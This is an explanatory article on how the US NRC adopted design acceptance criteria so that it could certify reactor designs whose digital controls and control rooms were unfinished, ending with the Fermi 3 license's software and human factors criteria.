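# Design acceptance criteria for digital controls and control rooms in US reactor certification

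## What must be finished before a reactor design is certified?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted design acceptance criteria in 1992 so that it could approve standard reactor designs whose digital controls and control rooms were unfinished. The criteria set limits, methods and procedures for the remaining design work, and the company that builds the plant must meet them before it loads nuclear fuel. They are an exception to the ordinary rule, dating from 1989, that the designer finishes the design before the NRC approves it.

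At the NRC, "the Commission" means the commissioners, who govern the agency and vote on its rules and policies. The staff, the agency's technical and legal employees, reviews applications and sends the commissioners recommendations in papers whose numbers begin with SECY. The commissioners reply in memoranda that tell the staff how to proceed. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) is an independent committee of experts that Congress established in the Atomic Energy Act to advise the Commission on reactor hazards and the adequacy of proposed safety standards. The Commission may disregard the committee's advice, but it cannot certify a design until it has the committee's report. The committee's role may soon shrink. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the NRC announced a rule in November 2026 that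 would concentrate the committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant matters. The rule takes effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant adverse comments.

### From two licenses to one

Before 1989, a US power reactor needed two approvals under Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 50). A utility first obtained a construction permit based on a preliminary design. It completed the design while building the plant, then applied for an operating license. At that stage, NRC staff reviewed the final design, and opponents could contest it in a hearing. An unfinished control system was not a major obstacle to a construction permit, because the NRC would review the finished system later. However, many safety questions stayed open until the plant was mostly built and the owner had spent most of the money.

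In its Federal Register notice of April 18, 1989, the Commission said it created 10 CFR Part 52 to resolve safety and environmental issues before construction instead of after it. It also wanted standardization, meaning several plants built to one design, and considered the safety benefit of standardization more important than the early decisions. It reasoned that a single license for construction and operation could have secured early decisions without standard designs. When some commenters accused the Commission of shutting the public out, it replied that the public could still argue the same issues, but earlier. Part 50 stayed in force, and the NRC (2007) later described the new procedures as additions to the two-step process.

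Under Part 52, the first decision is whether to certify the design. A reactor vendor submits a standard design that is not tied to any site. The staff reviews it, the ACRS reports on the parts that concern safety, and the Commission proposes the certification as a regulation and invites public comment. If the Commission adopts the regulation, utilities can use the certified design in new applications for 15 years. A utility that wants to build the plant then applies for a combined license (COL), which covers both construction and operation. The license contains a list of inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), which must show that the owner built what the NRC licensed.

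The last decision is the fuel-load finding. Section 52.103(g) of the NRC's *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, the current text of Part 52, forbids the owner to operate the plant until the Commission finds that it meets the acceptance criteria. At least 180 days before the scheduled fuel load, the Commission publishes a notice, and people whose interests the plant may affect have 60 days to request a hearing. They must make an initial showing that the plant has not met or will not meet a criterion, and that this would undermine reasonable assurance of adequate protection. Someone who thinks the license terms themselves are wrong must file a separate petition, which does not delay fuel loading unless the NRC immediately orders otherwise. Much of what people can contest after the plant is built thus depends on how the acceptance criteria are worded.

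The NRC is now rewriting parts of this framework. Its rule *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* took effect on May 15, 2026. By the middle of the year, the agency had also proposed a much larger package, 17 measures by Power Magazine's count, that would revise both Part 50 and Part 52. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* highlights one measure that would remove "increased standardization" as a criterion for changes in design certification, though standardization had been the main way to make plants safer in 1989.

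### How complete is complete?

Section 52.47 requires an application to contain enough information for the Commission to reach "a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design" before it grants the certification. The information must also be detailed enough for the NRC to prepare inspection and acceptance requirements, and for a later applicant to write the specifications for buying and installing equipment.

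Much of the argument in 1989 was about how much of the plant a design had to cover. Shortly before, the Commission had proposed legislation that would have let it certify any "major portion" of a plant. NUMARC, an industry body, wanted the Commission to return to that policy. The Department of Energy, the vendor Westinghouse and the Union of Concerned Scientists all argued for whole plants. The Commission mostly agreed with them, because operating experience had shown that trouble in the turbines, feedwater and other outlying systems could endanger the reactor. It reasoned that a certification that ignored those systems could not be final. According to the Federal Register notice, designs that evolved from existing light-water reactors had to include everything that could affect safe operation, apart from elements that depend on the site. The usual examples are the cooling-water intake and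 the river, lake or sea that ultimately absorbs the plant's heat.

A design can cover every system in the plant without describing each in detail. *Requirements for Design Certification Under 10 CFR Part 52* (Taylor, 1990), an NRC staff paper from November 1990 (SECY-90-377), addressed how much detail the NRC should require. It defined four levels of detail by how alike the plants built to one design would be. At Level 4, the least detailed, the plants would share only the functions of selected safety equipment. At Level 3, all equipment that affects safety would have identical functions and performance, and at Level 2 it would also be physically similar. At Level 1, equipment would be physically identical throughout, which usually required data from the manufacturers' nameplates. The staff saw no safety reason to require Level 1.

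The staff thought Level 2 or better was feasible for everything except the site-specific systems. It estimated that an applicant could settle about 85 percent of the design with about half of the engineering hours. Taylor's paper listed what was practical and put the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, in the most advanced group, along with the reactor vessel and the primary coolant system. For that group, the vendor could have the final design under way by certification. This judgment contrasts with what the NRC accepted soon afterwards, though the list made no separate estimate for software. The staff also reported that General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (ABWR), then under review, still needed substantial design work to reach the recommended level.

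The commissioners answered unanimously on February 15, 1991, and their secretary sent their direction to the staff in *Requirements for Design Certification Under 10 CFR Part 52* (Chilk, 1991). The application should reflect a complete design for everything that can affect safe operation, except for site-specific, as-procured and as-built information. It should have at least as much detail as the final safety analysis report for a recently licensed plant at the operating stage. In that report, an owner describes the plant and makes the case for its safety. Because a designer cannot know which company will supply a valve ten years later, or the valve's exact dimensions, the commissioners allowed adjustments to fit the purchased hardware, within limits that the design had already set.

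This standard was demanding because a plant at the operating stage has a control system that has already been designed, programmed or wired, and installed. The commissioners softened it in one respect by accepting the staff's graded approach, under which the necessary detail depends on a system's relationship to safety. That did not obviously reduce the detail required for a protection system, which is very closely tied to safety.

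### Two tiers, and a test for a pump

A vendor gives the NRC far more information than anyone would want to make part of a regulation. Taylor (1992), in *Form and Content for a Design Certification Rule*, described the staff's proposal to divide this information into two tiers, which one design control document would hold. Tier 1, the certified part, contains the principal design descriptions, the ITAAC, the site conditions that the design assumes, and the requirements for connecting the design to parts of the plant outside its scope. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail, which the NRC approves but does not certify. An applicant has to adopt both tiers.

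Tier 1 is harder to change than Tier 2. A plant owner needs an exemption from the regulation to depart from Tier 1, and the request must address any loss of safety from the reduced standardization. Under the 1992 proposal, the owner could change Tier 2 without asking the NRC first, unless the change affected Tier 1 or the plant's technical specifications (its operating limits), or raised a safety question that the NRC had not reviewed. If the owner did change something in Tier 2, the NRC would no longer treat that matter as resolved, and opponents could raise it in a hearing. In 1990, the staff had wanted to require NRC approval for any change to Tier 2 before the combined license. Taylor's paper that year nonetheless listed good reasons for flexibility later on, including that manufacturers stop making parts and that technology improves during the life of a certification.

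The ITAAC are also hard to change because they are in Tier 1. An ordinary entry has three parts. The example below is made up, including its numbers, but follows the usual pattern.

| Design commitment | Inspection, test or analysis | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Each emergency cooling pump delivers at least 1,000 gallons a minute to the reactor vessel. | The owner runs each installed pump and measures the flow into the vessel. | The measured flow from each pump is at least 1,000 gallons a minute. |

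After running the test, the owner sends the NRC a closure notification with enough information to demonstrate the result. If a pump delivers only 900 gallons, the owner can repair it, replace it, or request both an exemption and a license amendment.

The test cannot show whether 1,000 gallons a minute is enough to cool the reactor in an accident. The designer must establish that by analysis, and the staff must accept the analysis, before certification. The commissioners insisted on this division in 1991. Their direction, which Chilk passed on, was that the NRC use ITAAC to confirm that the plant matches its certified design, and not to settle safety questions about the design or impose additional design requirements. That restriction is hard to reconcile with design acceptance criteria.

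### Digital protection systems and control rooms

Digital instrumentation and control (digital I&C) comprises the computers, software and networks that measure plant conditions, control equipment and shut the reactor down. The protection system is the most important part for safety. Its sensors track quantities such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and water level. If a reading crosses a preset limit, the system inserts the control rods to stop the chain reaction, and related equipment starts emergency cooling.

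Designers commonly provide four separate channels, each with its own sensors, processor and power supply. The reactor shuts down if any two channels signal a shutdown, so a single failed channel can neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause a needless one.

This arrangement protects much better against independent failures than against failures with a shared cause. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four channels fails to respond once in 1,000 demands and that the channels fail independently. The system fails only if at least three channels fail at once, which has a probability of about 4 × (1/1,000)³, or four in a billion. Now suppose that one in every hundred channel failures has a cause that all four channels share. The system then fails about once in 100,000 demands, some 2,500 times as often as before, and adding a fifth or sixth channel would make almost no difference.

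In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several redundant channels together. A flood or a wrongly calibrated set of instruments can do this to analog equipment, but software makes the problem worse. The four channels often run copies of the same program, so a programmer's mistake is present in every copy. Because all four monitor the same reactor, the conditions that trigger the mistake in one channel reach the others at nearly the same moment. Separate rooms and power supplies don't protect against such a mistake. Engineers therefore add a backup of a different kind, perhaps one without software, and closely control how programmers specify, write and check the code. Testing alone is not enough, because there are far too many possible combinations and sequences of inputs to try.

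Computer-based control rooms raise a different difficulty because they change how operators monitor and run the plant. In an older plant, operators face long panels of gauges, switches and alarm lights, each in a fixed place, and several people can take in the state of the plant at a glance. In a computer-based control room, they sit at workstations and call up displays on screens. The computers can sort alarms by importance, combine measurements and show emergency procedures beside live data. But operators see only the displays they have selected, and finding the right one is an extra task that may come at a bad moment. They also spend more time supervising automatic equipment and less operating the plant by hand. Human factors engineering is the design of displays, alarms, controls and procedures around what people can reliably do, and much of its evidence comes from watching trained crews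 handle simulated accidents.

In the control room section of the 1991 direction, Chilk wrote that the commissioners approved in principle a requirement for prototype tests of new technology, such as advanced control rooms, wherever the staff needed them to determine safety. The tests were meant to reveal unforeseen interactions between systems and show whether operators could absorb the information on the displays and use it to make correct decisions. The staff could instead rely on analysis, experience and other kinds of testing if these were enough to reach a conclusion. Because prototypes take a long time to arrange, the staff was to warn applicants as early as possible if one would be needed. Either way, the vendor needed a control room design specific enough for the staff to judge.

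## Why did the NRC accept criteria in place of finished designs?

Design acceptance criteria (DAC) came out of the NRC's first two reviews under Part 52, which covered General Electric's ABWR and Combustion Engineering's System 80+. Both companies applied before the rule was issued. General Electric applied in September 1987 under an appendix to Part 50, and it did not ask the NRC to consider its application under Part 52 until December 20, 1991, according to the NRC's *Standard Design Certification for the U.S. Advanced Boiling Water Reactor Design* (1995). Combustion Engineering applied on March 30, 1989, according to the NRC's 1997 certification of the System 80+. That was less than three weeks before the Commission issued Part 52. Neither company could have planned its application around the standard of completeness that the commissioners set in February 1991.

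In several areas, the two companies were not giving the staff the detail it usually reviewed before a final safety decision. The staff wrote to the Commission about advanced control rooms in August 1991 and about digital computers in September. On October 17, the staff briefed the commissioners on alternative approaches to certification, including DAC, and they asked for more information. In December, the commissioners encouraged the ACRS, through *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1991), to promptly review the guidelines for what DAC should contain.

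James Taylor, who headed the NRC staff as executive director for operations, answered the commissioners on February 19, 1992 with a paper titled *Use of Design Acceptance Criteria During 10 CFR Part 52 Design Certification* (Taylor, 1992), which the NRC numbered SECY-92-053. He gave two main reasons for the missing detail. Some technologies were changing so quickly that the NRC would be unwise to freeze the details many years before anyone was ready to build a plant. In other areas, the vendor lacked as-procured data, which describe the equipment an owner buys, or as-built data, which describe the completed plant.

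The staff expected to need DAC in four areas of the ABWR review:

| Area | What the vendor would not have at certification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Piping | Complete layouts, final stress analyses and data on purchased components | No as-built or as-procured data |
| Radiation shielding and airborne concentrations | Final details of shielding and of radioactivity in the plant's air | No as-built or as-procured data |
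| Control room | Detailed design of workstations, with their screen-based alarms, displays and controls | Changing technology, besides missing as-built and as-procured data |
| Advanced instrumentation and control | The digital equipment and software that would carry out the required functions | Changing technology, besides missing as-built and as-procured data |

Taylor wrote that much of the as-built and as-procured information would be missing in all four areas. Changing technology was a further problem for the control room and the digital controls.

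Missing equipment data was a stronger reason than changing technology. A vendor cannot know the properties of a valve that nobody has bought, but it could have designed a complete control system around the computers of 1992. The objection was that this system would be out of date by the time a utility ordered a plant. The commissioners' 1991 standard already let vendors leave out as-procured, as-built and site-specific information, but it had no exception for changing technology, so the control room and the digital controls needed a new one.

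### What the criteria had to establish

Taylor defined DAC as "prescribed limits, parameters, procedures, and attributes" that the NRC relies on, in a limited number of technical areas, to make its final safety determination for a certification. The criteria had to be objective, meaning measurable, testable, or open to analysis by a method the NRC had approved in advance. They would also be part of the ITAAC, so the plant owner had to meet all of them before loading fuel.

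An ordinary ITAAC entry, like the pump test, checks hardware against a finished design. When the vendor uses DAC, some of that design does not exist yet. In the certified document, the vendor instead specifies how the owner must complete the design and which analyses, tests and inspections will show that the result is acceptable.

Piping shows how this was supposed to work. A hot pipe expands and pushes against the pumps and valves at its ends, and the force a valve can withstand depends on who made it. Under Taylor's proposal, the certification rule would describe the analysis methods, the design process and the acceptance criteria for piping. Before certification, the staff would examine representative analyses in detail and decide whether to approve the method. Years later, the owner would apply the same method to the actual pipes and purchased components, and the staff would review the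 final analyses during construction.

Part 52 still required a final conclusion on all safety questions before certification. Taylor's solution was to require criteria detailed enough that any later design work satisfying them would not change the staff's safety conclusion. The NRC could then reach that conclusion without knowing which design the owner would choose, as long as every design that met the criteria was safe.

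This condition is demanding because a single unsafe design that meets the criteria would violate it. It is more plausible for pipes, whose stresses engineers can calculate, than for software. Taylor conceded that the criteria for digital controls would be "general in nature", since the detail was unavailable and the staff would accept several ways of building the system. For both software and control rooms, the staff planned to review some requirements before certification and inspect the development process afterwards.

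The staff also proposed limits on how much of a design could depend on DAC. Part 52 did not restrict them, but Taylor wanted to confine them to areas where technology was changing rapidly or where as-built or as-procured data were unavailable. The vendor and the staff would define in advance which parts of the plant qualified. Vendors should use as few DAC as possible, because unfinished systems make it harder to foresee how one system will disturb another. They also had to identify the interactions that might result. The criteria were not to complicate construction unnecessarily. The staff expected the use of DAC to vary between vendors and technical areas, however, and left open extending them to further areas in other designs.

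### The advisers' conditions

The ACRS discussed drafts of the paper with the staff at three meetings, the last on February 7, 1992. The committee sent its advice to the NRC's chairman, Ivan Selin, on February 14. The final version of the paper, dated February 19, still described the committee's views as forthcoming.

The committee supported DAC for limited applications. It recommended them only for the portion of a design feature where the technology was still evolving or the information was unavailable "for good reason", and only if the NRC could specify "practical and technically unambiguous criteria", as the ACRS recalled in *Closure of Design Acceptance Criteria for New Reactors* (2010). In the minutes of its February meeting, the ACRS (1992) noted that it had encouraged the staff to keep developing the process with the vendors and the industry.

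The letter also warned about the drawbacks of accepting criteria. Charles Wylie, a committee member who had designed power plants for 35 years, summarized the warnings for the commissioners on March 5, as transcribed in the NRC's *Periodic Meeting with the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (1992). Without a finished design, reviewers might miss harmful interactions between systems. The vendor's probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various accidents are, would have to rely on assumptions about how well the unfinished systems and their operators would perform. The license applicant, who would have to complete the design, might interpret the criteria differently from the original designer.

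Wylie and another member, Carlyle Michelson, had attached additional views to the letter. General Electric had intended to supply layouts of the piping, cable trays and ventilation ducts, but no longer planned to. Most of the committee thought that the staff could reach its safety decision from DAC without these drawings, but Wylie and Michelson disagreed. They argued that a reviewer has to know what equipment is nearby to judge what a burst pipe, a fire or a flood would do. Michelson pointed out that designers lay out the buildings, equipment and pipes before anyone buys valves. He estimated that a vendor could do about 95 percent of the design without as-procured data, which would mean that the missing data justified DAC for only the last 5 percent.

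James Carroll, who voted with the majority, was less worried about pipes, fires and floods because the vendors and the staff had dealt with them many times. He was more concerned whether anyone knew enough to write meaningful criteria for control rooms or digital control and protection systems. This was a problem for the staff's proposal because the rapid change that made it reasonable to postpone the design of the digital systems also left the NRC with little experience to draw on when it wrote their criteria.

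Selin questioned how much a complete design would help for software. He said reviewers cannot find every fault by reading flow charts and source code, and need the actual software to test. This is a good argument that a finished design on paper would have added less assurance for software than for pipes. But it also makes it harder to see how the staff could reach a final safety conclusion on software that no one had written. Selin also asked the committee to consider the risk of obsolete technology. He thought the industry had lost 20 years of progress in control rooms and instruments, and that the poor tools it gave operators greatly increased the risk of error.

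Harold Lewis, the committee's dissenter, wanted the NRC to go further and license plants mainly by functional requirements and audits. He said the staff examined only a tiny fraction of any design, and that there was "a kind of pretense" that the review had been complete. In 1974, Lewis took a group from an American Physical Society study to see the partly built Diablo Canyon plant in California. The visitors were used to the control rooms of particle accelerators, and they were appalled by the plant's. By Lewis's rough estimate, that control room went into service almost 15 years later.

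Lewis compared his approach to aircraft licensing, in which a manufacturer commits to an engine of a certain thrust and reliability from an approved list. The comparison supports functional requirements in general, but it is less helpful for unfinished software, because the engines on an approved list have already been designed, while DAC had to cover systems that did not yet exist.

### Would later plants be identical?

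Many different final designs could satisfy the same DAC, which threatened the standardization that Part 52 was meant to promote. Taylor expected that, for economic reasons, later owners would probably copy the first plant's final design unless a major technical advance made them consider a change.

Selin explained the reasoning at the March meeting, according to the NRC transcript. The first owner would have to build the computers and software, test them and show that they met the criteria, which would be expensive. A second owner who preferred Motorola chips to Intel chips would have to repeat the whole demonstration, but one who bought the same system could avoid most of the cost. Selin also assumed that a vendor hoping to sell a dozen plants would want to keep control of the design while the first owner completed it.

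Committee members doubted parts of this account. Carroll said that engineering firms such as Bechtel and Stone & Webster, not vendors such as General Electric, had traditionally done the piping analysis. Wylie added that each owner could hire a different firm and complete the same certified design in a different way. Selin took this concern seriously and acknowledged that the NRC could not require a second owner to copy the first. When Chester Siess asked whether the Commission wanted certified designs or standard ones, Selin replied that it would like standard designs but required certified ones. Siess also pointed out that four identical plants might all have the same weakness.

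The economic argument was strongest if several owners ordered plants at about the same time. Commissioner James Curtiss gave the example of five applicants who arrived together, with the same state of the art available to all of them. He wanted criteria tight enough that all five would very probably build the same system. The argument would be much weaker if the orders came ten years apart. The first plant's computers might be obsolete by then, so the technological change that had justified DAC would also give the next owner a reason to depart from the first design.

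The participants also disagreed about whether cost should influence the use of DAC. Curtiss recalled that the staff had told the ACRS it would not consider cost when deciding where to allow them. Selin thought cost was already part of the decision. A vendor could obtain as-procured data by buying the equipment before certification, but in his view the NRC did not require this because the reduction in risk would not justify the expense. He thought the NRC was accepting a promise about the remaining design work, and that its willingness to do so should depend on how much risk would remain and what it would cost to reduce that risk further.

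### What the Commission decided

SECY-92-053 was an information paper and did not ask the commissioners to approve DAC. Taylor recommended that they defer any decision until they had the committee's views. They did not vote on March 5 either. Selin concluded that the committee had found no fatal flaw but had not given unqualified support, and that much would depend on how the criteria worked in the actual designs.

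In the NRC transcript, Curtiss was generally comfortable with the staff's reasons for using DAC, but he questioned whether they should also cover site-specific matters, such as the body of water that absorbs the plant's heat. Selin thought they should not. In his view, the design should specify the range of site conditions it could tolerate, and the combined license review should check whether the site fell within that range. Commissioner Kenneth Rogers wanted to limit DAC to as few systems as possible. He said the largest questions concerned the control room and the instrumentation, and the discussion suggested that nobody knew much about what acceptable criteria for them would contain.

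DAC also risked becoming a way to meet the review schedule. Michelson told the commissioners that General Electric's safety analysis report had more than 300 open items, many of them major, and most open because information was missing. The company would have to supply either the information or "a promise, a DAC", and he expected at least ten very large sets of criteria. The staff's existing review plans explained how to reach a safety conclusion from design information, but not from "words alone". Selin answered that the grounds for using DAC did not include information being unknown by August 1992, when the staff intended to finish its safety evaluation.

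On April 1, the Commission asked the ACRS, which set up a special subcommittee, to review the DAC process. By June the ACRS was generally satisfied with the staff and General Electric's progress on the criteria. There were still only four sets of criteria, well below Michelson's estimate.

The staff followed its first paper with SECY-92-196, *Development of Design Acceptance Criteria for the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor*. In July, the staff told the committee that this paper discussed the criteria for radiation protection and piping, but it had not yet sent the committee the criteria for the control room. The staff thus had criteria to present first in the two areas that did not depend on changing technology. NUMARC, the industry body, sent the NRC its views on SECY-92-053 on April 30 and commented on SECY-92-196 on August 26. The NRC replied to both letters.

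The committee's support weakened in October, when it objected to how much work the control room and digital criteria left until after certification. In January 1994, however, it submitted its final report on the ABWR criteria. In its reply, *Final Report on the Use of Design Acceptance Criteria (DAC)* (1994), the NRC staff was pleased that the committee was generally satisfied that all four sets gave the staff a reasonable basis for its safety determination.

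Even after the two SECY papers, DAC would have legal force only once the Commission included them in a rule certifying a particular design. Until then, the Commission could change its mind. When the NRC proposed the ABWR rule on April 7, 1995, it explained that "Commission approval" of various staff positions was tentative, given so that the staff could review the application and prepare the proposal. The public could still comment on those positions or request an informal hearing. By then, the staff had been working with DAC for more than three years and had issued its final safety evaluation of the ABWR in July 1994.

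## What do the criteria for software and control rooms require?

The staff finished part of its review of the digital controls and control room before certification, settling what each system had to do. It left the rest to DAC, under which the plant owner would later work out how each system would do it.

For the digital controls, Taylor proposed a detailed review of block diagrams. A block diagram has a box for each function, such as measuring the reactor's water level or counting the channels that have detected a dangerous reading, and lines for the signals between the boxes. It does not show which computers perform the functions or how their programs work, but it is enough to answer many of the questions the staff used to ask about analog systems: whether one failure can block a shutdown, whether one cause can disable several channels, and whether a fault in other equipment can spread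 into the protection system. The answers gave the staff a set of functional requirements. The owner would later meet these requirements with digital equipment, following a formal development process, and the NRC would check the work at agreed points.

Fifteen years later, this approach was routine guidance. The NRC's *Instrumentation and Controls* (2007), Section 14.3.5 of the Standard Review Plan, the staff's handbook for reviewing applications, gives an example of a block-level review. If an applicant shows that a certain arrangement of blocks and channels satisfies the rule that no single failure may disable the protection system, an inspector only has to confirm that the finished system has that arrangement. For the rest of the design, the section allows DAC in place of detail because the technology is changing, which was also Taylor's reason. It repeats his condition that the criteria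 be detailed enough for a final safety determination, but gives no test for whether they are.

The staff can mark selected Tier 2 material as "Tier 2*", which an owner may change only with the NRC's prior approval. This marking is mostly for material that supports DAC. The NRC wanted owners to be able to change the software development process during the life of a certification, but only after review.

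Before certification, the staff settled a minimum inventory of the control room alarms, displays and controls that operators would need to carry out the emergency procedures and the other actions that the probabilistic risk assessment had shown to be important. Designers would develop the workstations, with their screens and menus, through a prescribed human factors process. Taylor compared this process to the control room reviews that the NRC had required after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Owners had carried out those reviews on existing control rooms, whereas the new process would apply human factors during design.

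### Software, phase by phase

Engineers divide a software project into phases so that they can check the results of each before relying on them in the next. In *Design Acceptance Criteria for Digital Instrumentations & Controls*, Ashcraft and Corp (2008), two members of the NRC staff, listed eight phases: planning, requirements, design, implementation, integration, validation, installation, and operation and maintenance. They warned that the whole cycle takes "hundreds of documents, thousands of pages". They also asked where in this sequence DAC end and ordinary ITAAC begin, a question that was still open 16 years after Taylor's paper.

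The license for Fermi 3, a reactor that the utility DTE Electric proposed to build in Michigan, has an answer for one plant. It uses a design by GE Hitachi called the ESBWR, a boiling water reactor that relies on natural circulation instead of pumps to move water through the core. Appendix C of the license, the NRC's *Enrico Fermi Nuclear Plant Unit 3 Inspections, Tests, Analyses, and Acceptance Criteria*, defines DAC in Section 1.4 as ITAAC that "set forth the processes and acceptance criteria for completing portions of design". Taylor's definition had begun with limits and parameters, and the license's definition begins with processes. The tables in the appendix label every DAC as such, and in the software table the labels stop after the design phase:

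| Phase | What the engineers typically produce | What the license requires | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plans for managing, writing, checking and testing the software | Each plan complies with the vendor's program manuals, and a review record concludes that the planning work followed the plans | DAC |
| Requirements | A specification of everything the software must do | A review record concludes that the work followed the plans | DAC |
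| Design | A description of the program's parts and the data they exchange | A review record concludes that the work followed the plans | DAC |
| Implementation | Source code, with reviews and tests of its parts | The work followed the plans | Ordinary ITAAC |
| Test | Results from running the software on its hardware | The work followed the plans | Ordinary ITAAC |
| Installation | Results of tests at the factory and at the plant | The work followed the plans, and the tested system complies with them | Ordinary ITAAC |

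The license has one test phase in place of Ashcraft and Corp's separate integration and validation phases. Operation and maintenance come after fuel load, so the license requires only a plan for them.

Planning takes up most of the table. The license divides the plant's most important software into nine groups of projects, including groups for automatic shutdown, neutron monitoring and emergency cooling. Each group needs twelve plans. Six cover management, development, integration, installation, operation and maintenance, and training. Five cover quality assurance, safety, verification and validation, configuration management, and testing. The last is a cyber security program. GE Hitachi based its list on an NRC guidance document, Branch Technical Position 7-14, according to a revision of the table that it sent to the NRC.

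In the verification and validation plan, the engineers specify who will compare the results of each phase with those of the previous phase, and who will check the finished system against its original requirements. A good plan gives this work to people who did not write the software. Configuration management tracks versions so that the program installed in the plant is the one that passed its tests. The software safety plan describes how the engineers will look for ways the program could contribute to an accident.

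The criteria for plans are short. The shutdown software's safety plan, for example, must comply with the criteria in GE Hitachi's quality assurance manual for software, which the license does not reproduce. During the ESBWR review, the NRC staff objected that the table had no clear link to a document containing the criteria for the plans, and that it was unclear where to find the criteria for the phase reviews. GE Hitachi responded by putting the criteria for the plans in Tier 2, with references to its own manuals wherever the detail was proprietary. Inspectors can read those manuals, but the public cannot tell from the license what an acceptable safety plan contains.

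At the end of the planning, requirements and design phases, the engineers write a baseline review record, which summarizes the state of the project before the next phase begins. The license requires these records to exist and to include the conclusion that the engineers followed the plans. It does not separately require the specification to be complete or the design to be correct. Completeness and correctness are judged in the reviews that the plans prescribe.

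In the installation phase, the owner or its contractor tests the performance and cyber security of each of the nine systems at the factory and again at the plant. A final test covers the complete I&C system with its sensors and the equipment it controls. Although these tests use real equipment, nearly all of their acceptance criteria still refer to the plans. A system passes its factory test if it complies with its software plans. The criterion contains no response time, error rate or number of test cases. The engineers would have to supply such figures in specifications and test procedures that did not exist when the NRC issued the license. The entry for the site performance test of the shutdown software refers to the cyber security program, while the corresponding entries for the other eight systems refer to the software plans. This looks like a copying error, which is easy to miss in a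 table of 199 nearly identical entries.

The criteria for the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor, could be looser still. *Design Acceptance Criteria for Digital Instrumentations & Controls* (Jackson, 2008), a talk to a working group on closing ITAAC, gives one as an example. Westinghouse committed to developing the protection system's hardware and software through a planned process, with documents and reviews for development, integration and testing, and installation. To meet the acceptance criterion, Westinghouse's customer needs a report concluding that the process sets out who is responsible for that work, what they have to do and how they keep track of versions. Read literally, the criterion concerns the description of the process. A report could truthfully conclude that the process provides for system tests and for recording their results even if the system had failed those tests, and the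 failure would have to be caught under other entries.

### The control room, from task lists to simulators

The minimum inventory for Fermi 3 lists 36 items for the main control room. Reactor power needs an alarm and a display. The valves that release pressure from the reactor so that cooling water can flow in by gravity need a display and a control. Shutting down the reactor needs an alarm, a display and a control. A second list has five items for the remote shutdown station, which operators would use if they had to leave the control room.

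GE Hitachi derived the lists from three groups of tasks. The first came from comparing the emergency guidelines, written jointly by owners of boiling water reactors, with the systems of the new design. The second consisted of the most important human actions in the risk assessment, and the third of the steps for reaching a safe shutdown from outside the control room. For each task, analysts worked out what the operator would have to know and do. An inspector can check the lists in the finished plant by calling up each display on a screen. This shows that the display exists, but not that an operator could find and understand it in an emergency.

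The human factors process is supposed to deal with that harder problem. The license follows the elements of NUREG-0711, the NRC's guide for reviewing human factors programs. In Taylor's proposal, the first check would have been on the design team, with criteria for its members' qualifications and for its procedures, including those for task analysis and for prototypes of new technology. For Fermi 3, GE Hitachi described the team in an overall plan for the NRC staff to review before design work began, and the team has no entry of its own in the table. Separate plans describe the methods for the later elements, and most of the entries check that the designers followed those plans:

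| Element | The designers' task | What the report on it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Operating experience review | Collect problems that operators had at earlier plants | The sources reviewed, and how the designers resolved the risky human actions found in predecessor plants |
| Function analysis and allocation | Decide which functions keep the plant safe, and whether people or machines perform them | The safety functions, the systems that support them and the allocation |
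| Task analysis | Break the operators' work into steps, with the information and controls each step needs | The list of tasks, and examples of detailed results |
| Staffing and qualifications | Decide how many operators the plant needs and what they must know | The design requirements first, and later the final staffing levels and the reasons for them |
| Human reliability analysis | Estimate which human errors contribute most to the risk of an accident | The important actions first, and later how the design reduces their risk |
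| Interface design | Design the displays, alarms and controls | The style guide and specifications first, and later the final inventory, with every minimum item in it |
| Verification and validation | Check the design against its requirements and try it with operators | The conclusions, the reasons for them, and how the designers resolved the problems they found |
| Design implementation | Compare the finished control room with the design | The results of the comparison, and any problems still open |
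| Human performance monitoring | Plan how to notice later if operators' performance declines | The strategy and a database for corrective actions |

Each of the first six elements has an entry that counts as a DAC. The fourth, fifth and sixth also have an ordinary entry for the final results, and the last three have only ordinary entries. NUREG-0711 puts procedures and training between interface design and validation, but the license marks the two entries at that point as deleted.

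These elements depend on one another. If the designers leave out a task early on, they may never give the operators a display for it. The integrated system validation offers the best chance of finding such an omission. Trained crews use the complete interface in a simulator while evaluators watch them handle failures and accidents. This validation is more like the piping analysis than the software plans are, because people observe how the design performs.

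The seventh human factors DAC, which concerns the scenarios for these trials, is unusually specific. The scenarios must meet the criteria in six named sections of NUREG-0711 on sampling plant conditions, the simulator, defining scenarios, measuring performance, designing the tests and analyzing the data. Unlike the criteria for the software plans, these criteria are the NRC's own and are public. Preparing the scenarios and measures in advance also makes it harder for the designer to favor situations that the new control room handles well.

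The license sets no pass mark for the operators and does not specify how many crews must take part, how quickly they must respond or how often they must succeed. The program's goals include "acceptable operator workload" and a high degree of awareness of the plant's condition, without numbers for either. The evaluators choose the performance criteria when they develop the scenarios. The report on the finished control room must also summarize the "turnover" of remaining discrepancies, which suggests that a control room could pass with some known problems unresolved. That may be reasonable for a badly worded label, but the license does not specify how serious an unresolved problem may be.

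### One criterion from certification to fuel load

Responsibility for the requirements phase of Fermi 3's shutdown software moves from one organization to another. Before certification, GE Hitachi draws the block diagrams, proposes the wording of the criterion and writes the manuals for developing the software. The NRC staff reviews all of these. Nobody has written the software's detailed requirements yet, so the staff judges only the functions in the diagrams and the process in the manuals. When the NRC issues the license, it copies the criterion into Appendix C.

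The owner has a contractor, probably GE Hitachi, write the twelve plans for the shutdown software. Engineers follow the plans to turn each block in the diagrams into precise statements of which sensors the program reads and how often, what reading counts as dangerous, how quickly the program must respond, and what it does if a sensor fails. Reviewers trace every statement back to the system's functions. They record errors, the engineers correct them, and the team writes the baseline review record. If the team concludes in the record that this work followed the plans, the project meets the criterion, and the owner can notify the NRC.

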